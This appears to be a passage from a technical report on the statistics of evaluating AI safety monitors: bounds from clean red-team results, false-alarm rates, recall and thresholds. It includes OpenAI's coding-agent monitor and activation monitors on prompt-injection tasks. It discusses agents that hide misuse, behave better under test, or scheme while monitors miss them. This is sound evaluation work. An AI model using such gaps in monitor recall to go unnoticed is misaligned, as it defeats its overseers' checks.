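An upper bound does not tell a developer how strongly a clean result favours one event rate over another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures this with a likelihood ratio. She works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company, but her calculations are short enough for readers to check themselves. She compares an elevated rate of harmful answers with an acceptable rate half as high, because a reduction by half is what safety reports most commonly claim. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result at the elevated rate divided by its chance at the acceptable rate:

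[(1 − elevated rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]ⁿ

Multiplying the odds on the elevated rate before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. Kaur's main example has 520 prompts, the same number as AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The table gives the factor by which a clean result lowers the odds for her 520 prompts and for the credential monitor's 2,000 runs.

| Elevated rate against acceptable rate | 520 clean prompts | 2,000 clean runs |
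|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 against 1 in 200 | 14 | about 24,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 against 1 in 2,000 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 against 1 in 20,000 | 1.03 | 1.11 |

A test with no positive events is strong evidence that such events aren't common, but it gives almost no help in telling one low rate from another. Suppose a developer thinks a model's event rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. After 520 prompts with no events, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to about 44%. A model with that higher rate would produce no events in 520 prompts 59% of the time.

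A clean result can also be weaker or stronger evidence than a single failure. When Kaur compares 1 in 1,000 with 1 in 2,000, one harmful answer among 520 raises the odds on the higher rate by a factor of 1.54, which is more than a clean result lowers them. The two are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is 0.133%, or 1 in 750, which she calls the crossing rate. Above that rate, a clean result is the stronger evidence. The crossing rate is inversely proportional to the number of units, so for 2,000 runs it is about 1 in 2,900.

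These figures depend on which two rates are compared. If the alternative to 1 in 1,000 is that the event never happens, 2,000 clean runs lower the odds by a factor of 7.4 instead of 2.7. Kaur compares a rate with half that rate, which takes more data to tell apart. Her broader conclusion holds either way, because the number of units needed grows in proportion as the event becomes rarer. In her example, a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as a needless delay. Starting from even odds, this regulator would want the odds to fall by a factor of 100, which takes 915 clean prompts at an elevated rate of 1 in 100 and 9,204 at 1 in 1,000. The largest of the eight test suites she examined has 2,100 prompts.

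Besides running more prompts, evaluators can have human testers keep adapting their attacks. In Kaur's illustration, such a campaign draws harmful behaviour from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a single failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If campaigns succeeded against 85% of acceptable models instead, a failed one would divide the odds by only 1.5. To measure the success rate against unsafe models, testers need a model known to misbehave, and they have to count each campaign as one unit, even if it contains a hundred attempts that build on each other.

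### When the bound is too low

The bound of 0.15% is justified only if the runs are independent, the labels are correct and the runs come from the population the developer cares about. Otherwise, the true event rate may be well above 0.15%.

In the earlier example of 200 tasks with ten repeats that always agree, the evaluators have only 200 independent observations, and the bound is 1.5%. Repeats usually agree less than that. A common correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of repeats per task and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten repeats and a correlation of 0.1, the 2,000 runs count as about 1,050 and the bound is about 0.28%. Kaur regards this correction as a rough guide and recommends modeling the correlation directly. A sample without events cannot show how strongly events cluster, so the evaluators have to take the correlation from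 other data or assume a value.

Repeated sampling can also make it unclear whether an evaluator has counted prompts or responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's published figures for its model Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful. The figures therefore give a rate per prompt rather than the rate per response that users would experience.

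Wrong labels have a more direct effect. If reviewers recognise only a share *s* of the events in the runs they read, finding none bounds p × s at 0.15%, so the event rate p could be as high as 0.15%/s. This upper bound is 0.30% if reviewers recognise half of the events and 1.5% if they recognise a tenth. The missed-event bound rises in the same way. Reviewers and the monitor may also overlook the same events, for instance when an agent hides what it is doing, and each of these enters the table as a true negative.

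Medical researchers have long dealt with this problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial without adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. *Meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical studies with antisense oligonucleotide therapies* notes that when a study does not mention a side effect, it is often unclear whether nobody had it or nobody reported it.

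In *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) raise the same issue for privacy tests, in which an attacker tries to recover information about individuals from a released dataset or model. A failed attack may mean that the data is safe or that the attack was too weak. They want testers to validate such tests on cases with a known outcome and to state the smallest leak a test could have detected.

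Evaluators can check their reviewers the same way, by adding runs with staged credential misuse without telling the reviewers which ones are staged. If the reviewers recognise all of 60 staged misuses, the zero-event bound applied to their errors implies that they overlook at most about 5% of misuses of this kind. Accounting for these missed misuses raises the bound on the event rate only from 0.15% to 0.16%, or slightly more with the uncertainty in both figures included. Staged misuse may be easier to recognise than real misuse, so evaluators should make it as inconspicuous as they can.

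The assumption about the population is the hardest to check. Kaur points out that finding no events in one set of inputs places no limit on the event rate in another set, unless something links the two. Suppose 5% of the runs in use involve a kind of task that the 2,000 test runs did not include. In the worst case, all of those runs contain the event, and the bound for all runs is 5% + 95% × 0.15%, or about 5.1%. An agent that behaves better when it recognises a test creates a similar gap between testing and use, even if the tasks are identical.

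Kaur also compared the wording of prompts in two public benchmarks with that of 9,089 real user queries, using a score that is higher when the wording is more similar. Prompts within the benchmarks scored about 0.18 against each other and about 0.06 against the real queries. This shows that the benchmarks do not represent everyday traffic. They may still resemble the requests of people who attack a model, as their designers intended, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

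When a developer deliberately tests on different tasks from those in actual use, Li and colleagues' method can correct for the difference if the developer knows how the two task distributions are related. The method also lets the developer replace some human labels with labels from a cheap automatic judge, as long as people still label the rest.

### Runs that nobody reads

Everything so far assumes that reviewers read all 2,000 runs. Many monitoring systems send only the alarms to people. Suppose the reviewers had read the 14 runs with alarms, found no misuse in them and left the other 1,986 unread. The likelihood would then be

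[(1 − p) × f]¹⁴ × [1 − p × r − (1 − p) × f]¹⁹⁸⁶

When reviewers read only the alarms, each unread run contributes only the probability that the monitor raises no alarm, whether or not the run contains misuse. An event rate of 0 with a false-alarm rate of 0.7% fits these data perfectly, and so does an event rate of 50% with a false-alarm rate of 1.4% and a recall of 0. Agents might therefore be misusing credentials in half of all runs while the monitor misses every case, and the reviewers would see the same 14 false alarms.

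Confirming real events among the alarms lets reviewers estimate only the product of the event rate p and the recall r. If one run in 1,000 raises an alarm that turns out to be real, p × r is about 0.1%. The event rate could then be 0.1% with perfect recall, or 10% with a recall of 1%.

OuterSignal's system counts records that score below the cut-off as negatives without sending them to the judge. Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues compared the classifier's query-time scores with the system's recorded verdicts. About 1.37 million record-criterion pairs had a query-time score below the cut-off, and the judge had accepted 0.42% of them, or nearly 5,800. These pairs must have scored above the cut-off when the system first processed them. The judge might have accepted still more if it had seen the pairs that scored too low the first time.

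Reading a random sample of the silent runs puts an upper bound on the number of misses. If reviewers read 300 of the 1,986 silent runs and find no misuse, at most about 1% of the silent runs contain misuse, with 95% confidence. This bound is weaker than the 0.15% from reading every run, but it does not depend on how good the monitor is.

Such a sample can also put a lower limit on recall when some alarms are real. Suppose a detector raises 1,000 alarms in a million runs, and 100 of them are real. Reviewers read 3,000 silent runs and find no events, so at most 0.1% of the silent runs, or about 1,000, contain an event. Recall is then at least 100/1,100, or 9%. To show that recall is at least 50%, the reviewers would have to limit the misses to 100, which means reading about 30,000 silent runs without finding an event. Sampling the runs that scored just below the threshold would probably turn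 up misses faster, but finding none there would be little evidence about the runs with lower scores.

Some detectors raise no alarm at all. The probability that a unit raises an alarm is p × r + (1 − p) × f. After *n* independent units without an alarm, the rule of three bounds this sum at 3/n. Neither part can be larger than the sum, so p × r is at most 3/n, and the event rate is at most

3 / (n × r)

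If the detector has perfect recall, the upper bound on the event rate is the same as for a sample that reviewers have read in full. At 10% recall the bound is ten times as high, and at zero recall it is infinite. An evaluator who does not know the recall therefore cannot bound the event rate.

A long run without alarms is more informative about the false-alarm rate than about recall. Winkler and colleagues describe an experimental blood test for rare metabolic disorders in newborns, which gave about 13,000 correct negatives before its first positive, the daughter of one of the authors. Those negatives put an upper bound of 0.023% on the false-alarm rate. To calculate the probability that she had the disorder, they also needed its frequency, about 1 in 250,000, and the test's recall, which they put at 99.9% and which the negatives could not supply. The probability was 1.8% using the upper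 bound and 5.3% using their best estimate of the false-alarm rate, 1 in 14,000. The upper bound made the disorder look less likely, so it is not a cautious input to a calculation in which a higher false-alarm rate is reassuring.

Falling alarm counts are ambiguous for the same reason, since fewer real alarms may mean fewer events or lower recall. Maintainers of security software often lower recall on purpose, by adding exceptions that stop a rule from raising false alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) tracks nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for spotting attacks in computer logs. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exceptions were still in force after three years. Among exceptions based on a file path, an attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64.1% by choosing the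 right file name. The study examined the rules' text and did not count missed attacks, but it shows how a detector can come to raise fewer alarms while the event rate stays the same.

### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents its staff use. According to Tarre's (2026) news report on that description, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, the monitor uses the model GPT-5.4 Thinking to read an agent's actions and reasoning after each session. It assigns suspicious cases a severity level and passes them to people. In five months it covered tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's work). About 1,000 conversations raised moderate-severity alerts, many of them from OpenAI's deliberate tests. No real conversation raised an alert at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misbehaviour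 such as coherent scheming.

This is a case of zero alarms. People see only the conversations that the monitor flags, so nobody has established that the silent ones contain no serious misbehaviour. Taking 10 million as a cautious figure for the number of trajectories, and assuming that they are independent, the bound 3/(n × r) gives the following:

| Recall for top-severity behaviour | Upper bound on the event rate | Expected events in 10 million, at most |
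|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 in 10 million | 3 |
| 10% | 3 in 1 million | 30 |
| 1% | 3 in 100,000 | 300 |
| 0.01% | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 0% | none | 10 million |

The absence of alerts gives no reason to prefer one row to another. Most readers would probably rule out the rows with the lowest recall, because a recall near zero may seem implausible for a capable monitor that reads an agent's reasoning, but they would be relying on their own judgement of the monitor. According to Tarre, OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure the monitor's false-negative rate on open-ended real traffic.

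Two other results in the report do bear on recall. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, but Tarre does not give the number of reports, and misbehaviour that an employee notices may be easier to catch than misbehaviour that an agent conceals. The monitor also scored perfectly in a test where an agent tries to sabotage changes to code, but OpenAI says this test is in several respects easier for the monitor than real use. Neither result justifies choosing the top row of the table for scheming.

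Less than 0.1% of traffic, mostly in custom or local setups, is outside the monitor's coverage, which further limits what the data can establish. If that share applies to trajectories, as many as 10,000 out of every 10 million could go unmonitored. Unless OpenAI has other evidence about what agents do in those setups, the upper bound on the event rate across all traffic would be about 0.1% even with perfect recall, more than 3,000 times the bound for the monitored part.

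OpenAI could bound the rate of missed misbehaviour without relying on the monitor's recall by having people read a random sample of the unflagged trajectories. This would reduce its employees' privacy, which OpenAI argues it protects by showing people only the flagged cases. The bound would also be loose. If reviewers read 30,000 unflagged trajectories and recognised no serious misbehaviour, up to 0.01% of all unflagged trajectories could still contain some, or 1,000 in 10 million.

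## Measuring false alarms from negatives alone

Each of the 2,000 negative runs either triggers an alarm or doesn't, so together they measure the credential monitor's false-alarm rate directly. With 14 alarms, the estimate is 14/2,000, or 0.7%. The 95% exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval, which accounts for chance variation in the number of alarms, runs from 0.38% to 1.17%. The lower end is the rate at which 14 or more alarms would have a 2.5% probability, and the upper end is the rate at which 14 or fewer would. Four times as many runs with the same share of alarms would narrow the interval to 0.53%–0.91%, about half the width.

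An evaluator who only has to show that the false-alarm rate is low enough can use the whole 5% error allowance for a one-sided upper bound. That bound is 1.09%, so the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1.1%, but not that it is below 1%.

The interval is valid only if the developer fixed the threshold before the test. Suppose the developer instead tries 20 versions of the monitor on the same runs and reports the one with the fewest alarms. If every version has a true rate of 0.7% and their alarms are independent, the best will typically raise seven or eight alarms, an apparent rate of about 0.4%, by luck.

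The false-alarm rate also depends on what the evaluators label as a negative. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that warns when an agent is about to fail its task, and they define the false-alarm rate as the share of successful runs on which the monitor raises an alarm. They checked 265 successful customer-service runs against five rules for using tools and found violations in 21. An alarm on one of those 21 runs is false if the monitor is meant to detect task failure, but it may be correct if the monitor is meant to detect rule violations.

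### Alarms per day

People who staff a review team need the false alarm rate converted into a workload. Suppose the developer's agents complete 10,000 runs a day and each alarm takes ten minutes to review.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (lower end) | 38 | 6 hours |
| 0.7% (estimate) | 70 | 12 hours |
| 1.17% (upper end) | 117 | 20 hours |

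The test results are not enough to determine whether the developer needs one reviewer or three. If the event rate is within its 0.15% bound, real alarms would add at most about 15 alerts a day. OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents produces far less work. SecurityBrief New Zealand also reports roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts from it, which is about seven a day over five months.

A heavy workload can also make reviewers less careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's actions. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic sells the automatic alternative to manual approval, and the testers were answering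 routine permission requests on code that wasn't their own, rather than alarms from a detector. Still, the decline suggests that a team shouldn't assume its reviewers will judge the hundredth false alarm as carefully as the first.

### A ceiling on precision

The false-alarm rate and the bound on the event rate together limit precision, the share of alarms that are real. Precision is highest when recall is 100% and the event is as common as the data allow. With an event rate of 0.15% and a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, the formula gives

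0.0015 / (0.0015 + 0.9985 × 0.007) = 0.177

On these figures, precision would be at most about 18% even if the monitor caught every misuse, so reviewers should expect at least four out of five alarms to be false.

This 18% is a plug-in figure, not a confidence bound, because it combines an upper bound on one quantity with a point estimate of another. At the lower end of the false-alarm interval, the same calculation gives 28%. The evaluators can get a proper bound from the alarms alone. None of the 14 alarms was real, and if the runs are independent, these alarms are a random sample of those the monitor would raise in this population. The zero-event formula with n = 14 then gives a 95% upper bound on precision of 1 − 0.05^(1/14), or 19%, without any assumption about recall.

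Authors sometimes report false alarms as a share of all alarms, which is one minus precision. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream agent monitors were on safe trajectories, and attributed this partly to permissive thresholds and to criteria that include borderline cases. A reader who mistook these figures for false-alarm rates would think the monitors flagged about half of all safe trajectories. The figures also depend on the share of unsafe trajectories in the test data, so they do not apply to settings where unsafe behaviour is much rarer.

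### The unit on which an alarm costs something

The evaluators should count false alarms in the unit that bears their cost. If an alarm stops a run and calls a person, that unit is the run, even if the monitor scores every step separately. With a false-alarm rate of *f* per step and *k* independent steps, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

At 5% per step, this is 22.6% for five steps, 40.1% for ten and 64.2% for twenty. These figures assume that steps raise alarms independently, which cannot be tested from the per-step rate alone. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the limits that hold without this assumption. The rate per run is lowest, at *f*, when all the steps raise alarms together, and highest, at *k* × *f*, when no two steps in a run both raise one. For ten steps at 5%, the rate per run could be anywhere from 5% to 50%.

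Long runs require very low false-alarm rates per step. If steps were independent, a monitor that scored each step of a 400-step run separately would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 57,000 steps to match the credential monitor's 0.7% per run.

False alarms also build up when a detector applies many rules to the same action. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested models that check a coding agent's proposed actions against 23 rules, such as rules against permanent deletion or reading credentials. Beno writes for Agent Approve, a company that uses such models in its product. He fixed the alarm threshold at 0.5 before running the models, then measured both the false-alarm rate per rule and the share of 252 harmless actions on which at least one rule raised an alarm.

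| Model and rule text | False-alarm rate per rule | Harmless actions interrupted | Expected if rules were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14, short definitions | 2.49% | 30.6% | 44% |
| Jev 1.14, definitions with examples | 0.83% | 4.8% | 17% |
| Perplexity Decider v1.2, short definitions | 1.15% | 11.5% | 23% |
| Clef Flash, short definitions | 0.46% | 12.3% | 10% |

Perplexity Decider's rate per rule was two and a half times Clef Flash's, but the two interrupted nearly the same share of harmless actions. The rates per rule include alarms on actions that broke some other rule, which is one reason the last column is only a rough guide. An evaluator who wants to know how often a detector interrupts harmless work has to count the interruptions directly, as Beno did.

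How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens next. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that blocks dangerous actions by the company's coding agent. Its false-alarm rate was 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by employees' agents. Over 100 independent actions, that rate would give a 33% chance of at least one false alarm. But the agent normally has to retry only once after a block, and the system stops to involve a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would happen about once in 16 million sequences of three actions. Such runs are probably more common in practice, because an agent that retries a blocked action may propose something similar that the classifier blocks for the same reason.

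Rates for different units, such as sessions and actions, are not directly comparable. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, contain at least one block. A session contains many actions, and some of the blocks may have been correct, so this figure does not show that the classifier performs worse there than on employees' actions.

For a detector that watches a continuous stream, the number of false alarms per hour is usually more informative. If the 2,000 credential runs took half an hour each, the monitor raised 14 false alarms in 1,000 hours, or one every 71 hours on average. A low rate per frame can still mean many false alarms per hour. At ten video frames a second, a rate of 0.7% per frame comes to 252 an hour.

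Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, makes this conversion for surveillance detectors that look for unusual frames. With thresholds set to catch 90% of those frames, he reports a median of 31,931 false alarms an hour at ten frames a second. An hour at that rate has 36,000 frames, so the median detector raised alarms on about 89% of ordinary frames. Merging alarms on neighbouring frames would reduce the number an operator sees, perhaps by a lot, but would not make such a detector usable. An evaluator should state any merging rule and apply it before counting.

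### Alarms that come in clusters

The interval of 0.38% to 1.17% assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose again that the 2,000 runs are 200 tasks with ten repeats each. False alarms did occur, unlike the event, so the evaluators can see how they cluster by counting how many tasks produced them.

If the 14 alarms came from 14 different tasks, there is little sign of clustering and the interval is about right. If they came from two tasks with seven alarms each, the evaluators have only two independent occurrences. They can then use a bootstrap, which draws 200 tasks at random with replacement, keeps each task's ten runs together, recalculates the rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results runs from 0% to about 1.8%, but this interval is rough because all the alarms come from only two tasks. The precision bound weakens more, rising from 19% with 14 independent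 alarms to 78% with two.

Clustering also changes the rate per task. The same 14 alarms affect 7% of tasks in the first case and 1% in the second.

Beno wrote his test actions in families, each based on one scenario, and resampled whole families to calculate intervals. Adding examples to Jev 1.14's rules reduced interruptions by 25.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 13.2 to 40.8. Treating the 252 actions as independent would have given an interval at most about half as wide.

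### How many negatives it takes to set a threshold

A developer who wants to keep false alarms within a limit, such as 5% of runs, can choose a threshold using *calibration negatives*, which are negative runs kept out of the test set for this purpose. With few of them, the safest choice is to set the threshold at their highest score and raise an alarm only for scores above it.

To see how many are needed, call *s* the score that exactly 5% of all negatives exceed. The chosen threshold breaks the budget only if it lies below *s*, which requires every calibration negative to have scored below *s*. For *m* independent negatives, the probability of this is 0.95ᵐ. The developer wants it to be at most 5%:

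m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4

Setting a threshold for a 5% false-alarm budget with 95% confidence requires at least 59 independent negatives. This number comes from solving the zero-event bound for the sample size, since no alarms in 59 negatives gives a 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate of just under 5%.

Such a threshold may be so high that the detector catches very little. With more calibration negatives, the developer can lower the threshold and let a few negatives score above it, as long as the exact one-sided upper bound on the false-alarm rate, calculated from that number of alarms, stays within the budget.

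| False-alarm budget | Negatives needed, none above the threshold | Negatives needed, one above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

With only 23 negatives, the developer cannot show at 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is 10% or less. Even if none of the negatives raises an alarm, the upper bound on the rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/23), or 12.2%. A detector with a 10% false-alarm rate would raise no alarms on 23 negatives about 9% of the time, and ruling that rate out would require this probability to be below 5%.

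Some methods need fewer negatives because they offer a weaker guarantee. The monitor in *ConfGuard* (2026), designed for language-model agents used in machine maintenance, needs 19 trajectories for a 5% budget. If the threshold is the highest of *m* scores, the next negative has at most a 1/(m + 1) chance of exceeding it, which is 5% for 19 scores. This bound is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With a single set of 19, the chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 5% can be 38% (0.95¹⁹). Huang and colleagues likewise note that their 10% budget holds only in expectation. The larger sample is the better choice for a developer who will calibrate once and use that threshold for months.

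Both guarantees also assume that the negatives seen in deployment resemble the calibration negatives. In simulations, *ConfGuard* calibrated its monitor on machines with smooth operating patterns and then applied it to machines that switched between modes. The false-alarm rate averaged 4.0%, within the 5% budget, but reached 6.1% in one repetition.

### Gao's audit of activation monitors

Gao shows how these problems combine in practice. He audited *activation monitors*, small classifiers that read the internal numerical state of a language model as it processes text. He set thresholds for budgets of 5% and 10% with 95% confidence, using the method above, and applied them to separate test data. The audit covers four settings:

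- In Models Under Pressure, the monitor looks for high-stakes inputs.
- In LASR, it predicts whether a model will refuse a request before the model starts to answer.
- In AgentDojo, it predicts whether an agent will carry out an instruction that an attacker has planted in the output of a tool.
- In ST-WebAgentBench, it predicts whether an agent using a web browser will fail its task.

The combined monitors in the table use activations together with information visible in the text.

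| Setting and monitor | Calibration negatives | AUROC | Recall, 5% budget | False alarms, 5% budget | Recall, 10% budget | False alarms, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure, combined | 69 | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| LASR, combined | 372 | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo, last-token activations | 100 | 0.803 | 5.3% | 0% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
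| AgentDojo, combined | 100 | 0.799 | 2.6% | 0% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| AgentDojo, mean activations | 100 | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, activations | 23 | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

In AgentDojo, the agent attempted each case up to ten times. A case counted towards the false-alarm rate if at least one attempt was safe, and towards recall if at least one was unsafe. Of 82 cases, 75 had a safe attempt, 38 had an unsafe one and 31 had both. The AUROC of 0.922 is for single attempts, while the other two AgentDojo values are for whole cases.

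The mean-activation monitor had the highest AUROC of the three but caught none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% threshold. This can happen because AUROC averages over every pair of a positive and a negative, while the threshold depends on the few highest-scoring negatives. With 100 calibration negatives, the threshold is the second-highest score. A monitor that ranked every positive above 98 of those negatives but below the other two would have an AUROC of 0.98 on them and a recall of zero at that threshold. The difference in units widens the gap between AUROC and recall, because the threshold must exceed the highest score from all the safe attempts in a case.

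The other two AgentDojo monitors raised more false alarms than the 10% setting allowed. For the last-token activation monitor, the calibration data had given an upper bound of 8.9% on the false-alarm rate at that setting. On the test, it raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%), and the combined monitor did so in 15 (20.0%). Gao calculates that if the calibration and test cases came from the same population, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would be only 0.17%. It is more likely that the two sets of cases differed, which more calibration cases of the same kind would not have fixed.

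ST-WebAgentBench had 23 independent negatives for calibration, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% false-alarm budget. Gao's procedure therefore set no finite threshold, and the monitor raised no alarms. Gao reports this as an abstention, whereas a script that only counted alarms would have recorded a false-alarm rate of 0%.

An average can also hide a group that gets most of the alarms. On AgentDojo, a monitor that used only visible text raised two false alarms at the 5% threshold, a rate of 2.67%. Both came from the 14 tasks that used the messaging program Slack, a rate of 14.29%. The exact interval for the Slack rate runs from about 2% to 43%, so this result only justifies collecting more Slack tasks before relying on the overall figure.

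Gao required a recall of at least 80% at both budgets, and no monitor reached it. He chose the 80% figure himself, and an operator with no better option might accept 64%. The AgentDojo test also had fewer than the 40 positive cases he had set as a minimum. Activations were still useful in Models Under Pressure, where adding them to a text-based monitor raised recall at the 5% budget from 37.8% to 64.2%. But the audit shows that neither a high AUROC nor a certified threshold guarantees a usable alarm.

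### Silent monitors and hard negatives

A monitor that never raises an alarm has a false-alarm rate of 0%, the best possible. On the 2,000 credential runs, it would beat the real monitor, with an upper bound of 0.15% instead of 1.09%. An evaluator who uses negatives alone to choose between monitors will therefore favour the one that raises fewer alarms, whether it discriminates well or misses everything. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), which recommends calibrating a single threshold on a score that indicates safety, acknowledges that the resulting monitor is only as good as that score.

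Anthropic tested its classifier on positives as well as negatives. The classifier has a fast first stage that is meant to block too much, and a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the first one flags. The second stage reduced the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, but on 52 real dangerous actions, it raised the share that the classifier let through from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic could not have measured that increase with only the negatives.

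The rate also depends on how difficult the negatives are. A *hard negative* is one that closely resembles a positive. Beno included dry runs of dangerous commands, files moved to the trash rather than deleted, and deletion commands that only appeared inside a note. For the credential monitor, a hard negative would be a run in which the agent finds somebody else's credential and leaves it alone.

Suppose only 50 of the 2,000 runs were like this and all 14 false alarms came from them. The monitor's false-alarm rate would be 28% on those runs and 0% on the other 1,950. If the developer then moved the agent to a system where half of all runs expose such credentials, the overall rate would rise from 0.7% to 14%, with no change to the monitor or its threshold. At 10,000 runs a day, reviewers would face 1,400 false alarms instead of 70. Evaluators can check for this in advance by labelling hard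 negatives according to a written rule, without looking at the scores, and reporting the false-alarm rate on those runs separately. Fifty runs would be too few to estimate that rate precisely, since the exact interval for 14 in 50 is about 16% to 42%, but staging more is much easier than waiting for an agent to misuse a credential.

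## How many positives recall, AUROC and lead time need

With a single positive, recall and AUROC can be calculated, but the estimates are very uncertain. If the credential monitor caught the first real misuse, its measured recall would be 100%, but a monitor that catches only one misuse in ten would get the same result 10% of the time. The evaluators therefore need to know how quickly the uncertainty shrinks as positives accumulate and how many runs it takes to find them.

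### Recall

The table gives exact binomial intervals, calculated as for the false-alarm rate but with positives in place of negatives.

| Positives caught | Recall in the sample | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 0 | undefined | 0% to 100% |
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 2.5% to 100% |
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 29% to 100% |
| 7 of 8 | 87.5% | 47% to 99.7% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 69% to 100% |
| 12 of 13 | 92.3% | 64% to 99.8% |
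| 32 of 40 | 80% | 64% to 91% |

When a detector catches every positive, the lower end of the recall interval is easy to check by hand. For three out of three, it is 0.29, because a detector with that recall catches all three independent positives with probability 0.29³, or about 2.5%. The last row uses 40 positives, the minimum Gao set for his agent test, and its interval is still 27 percentage points wide.

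The result of 12 of 13 comes from *Automating the Expert Eye* (Rodriguez-Ramos, 2026), which describes an image classifier trained to find a rare kind of protein unfolding in recordings of single molecules being pulled apart. The paper reports a recall of 92.31% with no interval, but 13 positives are far too few to justify two decimal places. The false-alarm rate is estimated much more precisely, because 77 alarms on 957 negatives give 8.0%, with an interval from about 6.4% to 10%.

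Rodriguez-Ramos had 128 positives. He used 115 for training and validation and left 13 in the test set, so that positives would be as rare there (1.34%) as in realistic use. But recall does not depend on the number of negatives, and precision at any event rate follows from recall and the false-alarm rate. He could have tested on 40 positives and still calculated precision at 1.34%, though that would have left 27 fewer for training and validation.

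Evaluators often want to claim only that recall is *at least* some figure, so a one-sided limit is enough. If the monitor catches all *n* positives, they can claim a recall of at least *r* with 95% confidence once rⁿ is 0.05 or less:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(r)

| Claim, at one-sided 95% confidence | Positives needed, no misses | Positives needed, one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recall is at least 90% | 29 | 46 |
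| Recall is at least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Recall is at least 99% | 299 | 473 |

The counts match those for false-alarm budgets of 10%, 5% and 1% because the calculation is the same. The two-sided 95% interval after detecting 29 of 29 positives starts slightly lower, at 88%, because it allows 2.5% for error at the lower end instead of the full 5%.

A developer who collects exactly 29 positives can support the 90% recall claim only if the monitor catches all of them. A monitor with a true recall of 95% does so only 23% of the time. With 180 positives, the developer can allow up to 11 misses and still claim 90% recall, and the same monitor passes about 81% of the time.

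The bootstrap is a poor substitute for the exact interval when positives are few. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector for questions to which a language model gives an outdated answer, such as a former chief executive, although it can also produce the newer one. For the smallest of the four models, the test set had 32 positives and the detector caught one. The bootstrap interval for recall runs from 0% to 11%, while the exact binomial interval runs from 0.1% to 16%. Hossain and colleagues resampled whole subjects, which is sound because records about one subject are related, but a bootstrap only redraws the positives already in the sample. If the detector had caught all 32, every redraw would have given 100%, and the interval would have had no width. They call the figures for this model descriptive and list the number of positives in every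 part of their data, which lets readers spot the problem.

### AUROC

AUROC compares every positive with every negative, so five positives and 1,000 negatives give 5,000 pairs. These pairs are far from independent, because each positive appears in 1,000 of them. If one positive is unusually easy to detect, the detector will tend to rank all 1,000 of its pairs correctly.

The usual formula for the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, comes from Hanley and McNeil's 1982 radiology paper. *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018) sets out the derivation. For an AUROC of *A*, with *m* positives and *n* negatives, the formula is

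SE = √{ [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (m × n) }

Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both outscore the same random negative, and Q₂ is the probability that one random positive outscores two random negatives. Evaluators who have only the AUROC, A, can approximate Q₁ by A/(2 − A) and Q₂ by 2A²/(1 + A).

At an AUROC of 0.9, Q₁ is about 0.818 and Q₂ about 0.853. With five positives and 1,000 negatives, the last term in the square brackets is 999 × 0.0426, or 42.6, and the other two add only 0.12. The standard error is √(42.7/5,000), or 0.092.

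| Positives | SE with 100 negatives | SE with 1,000 negatives | SE with 100,000 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.093 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
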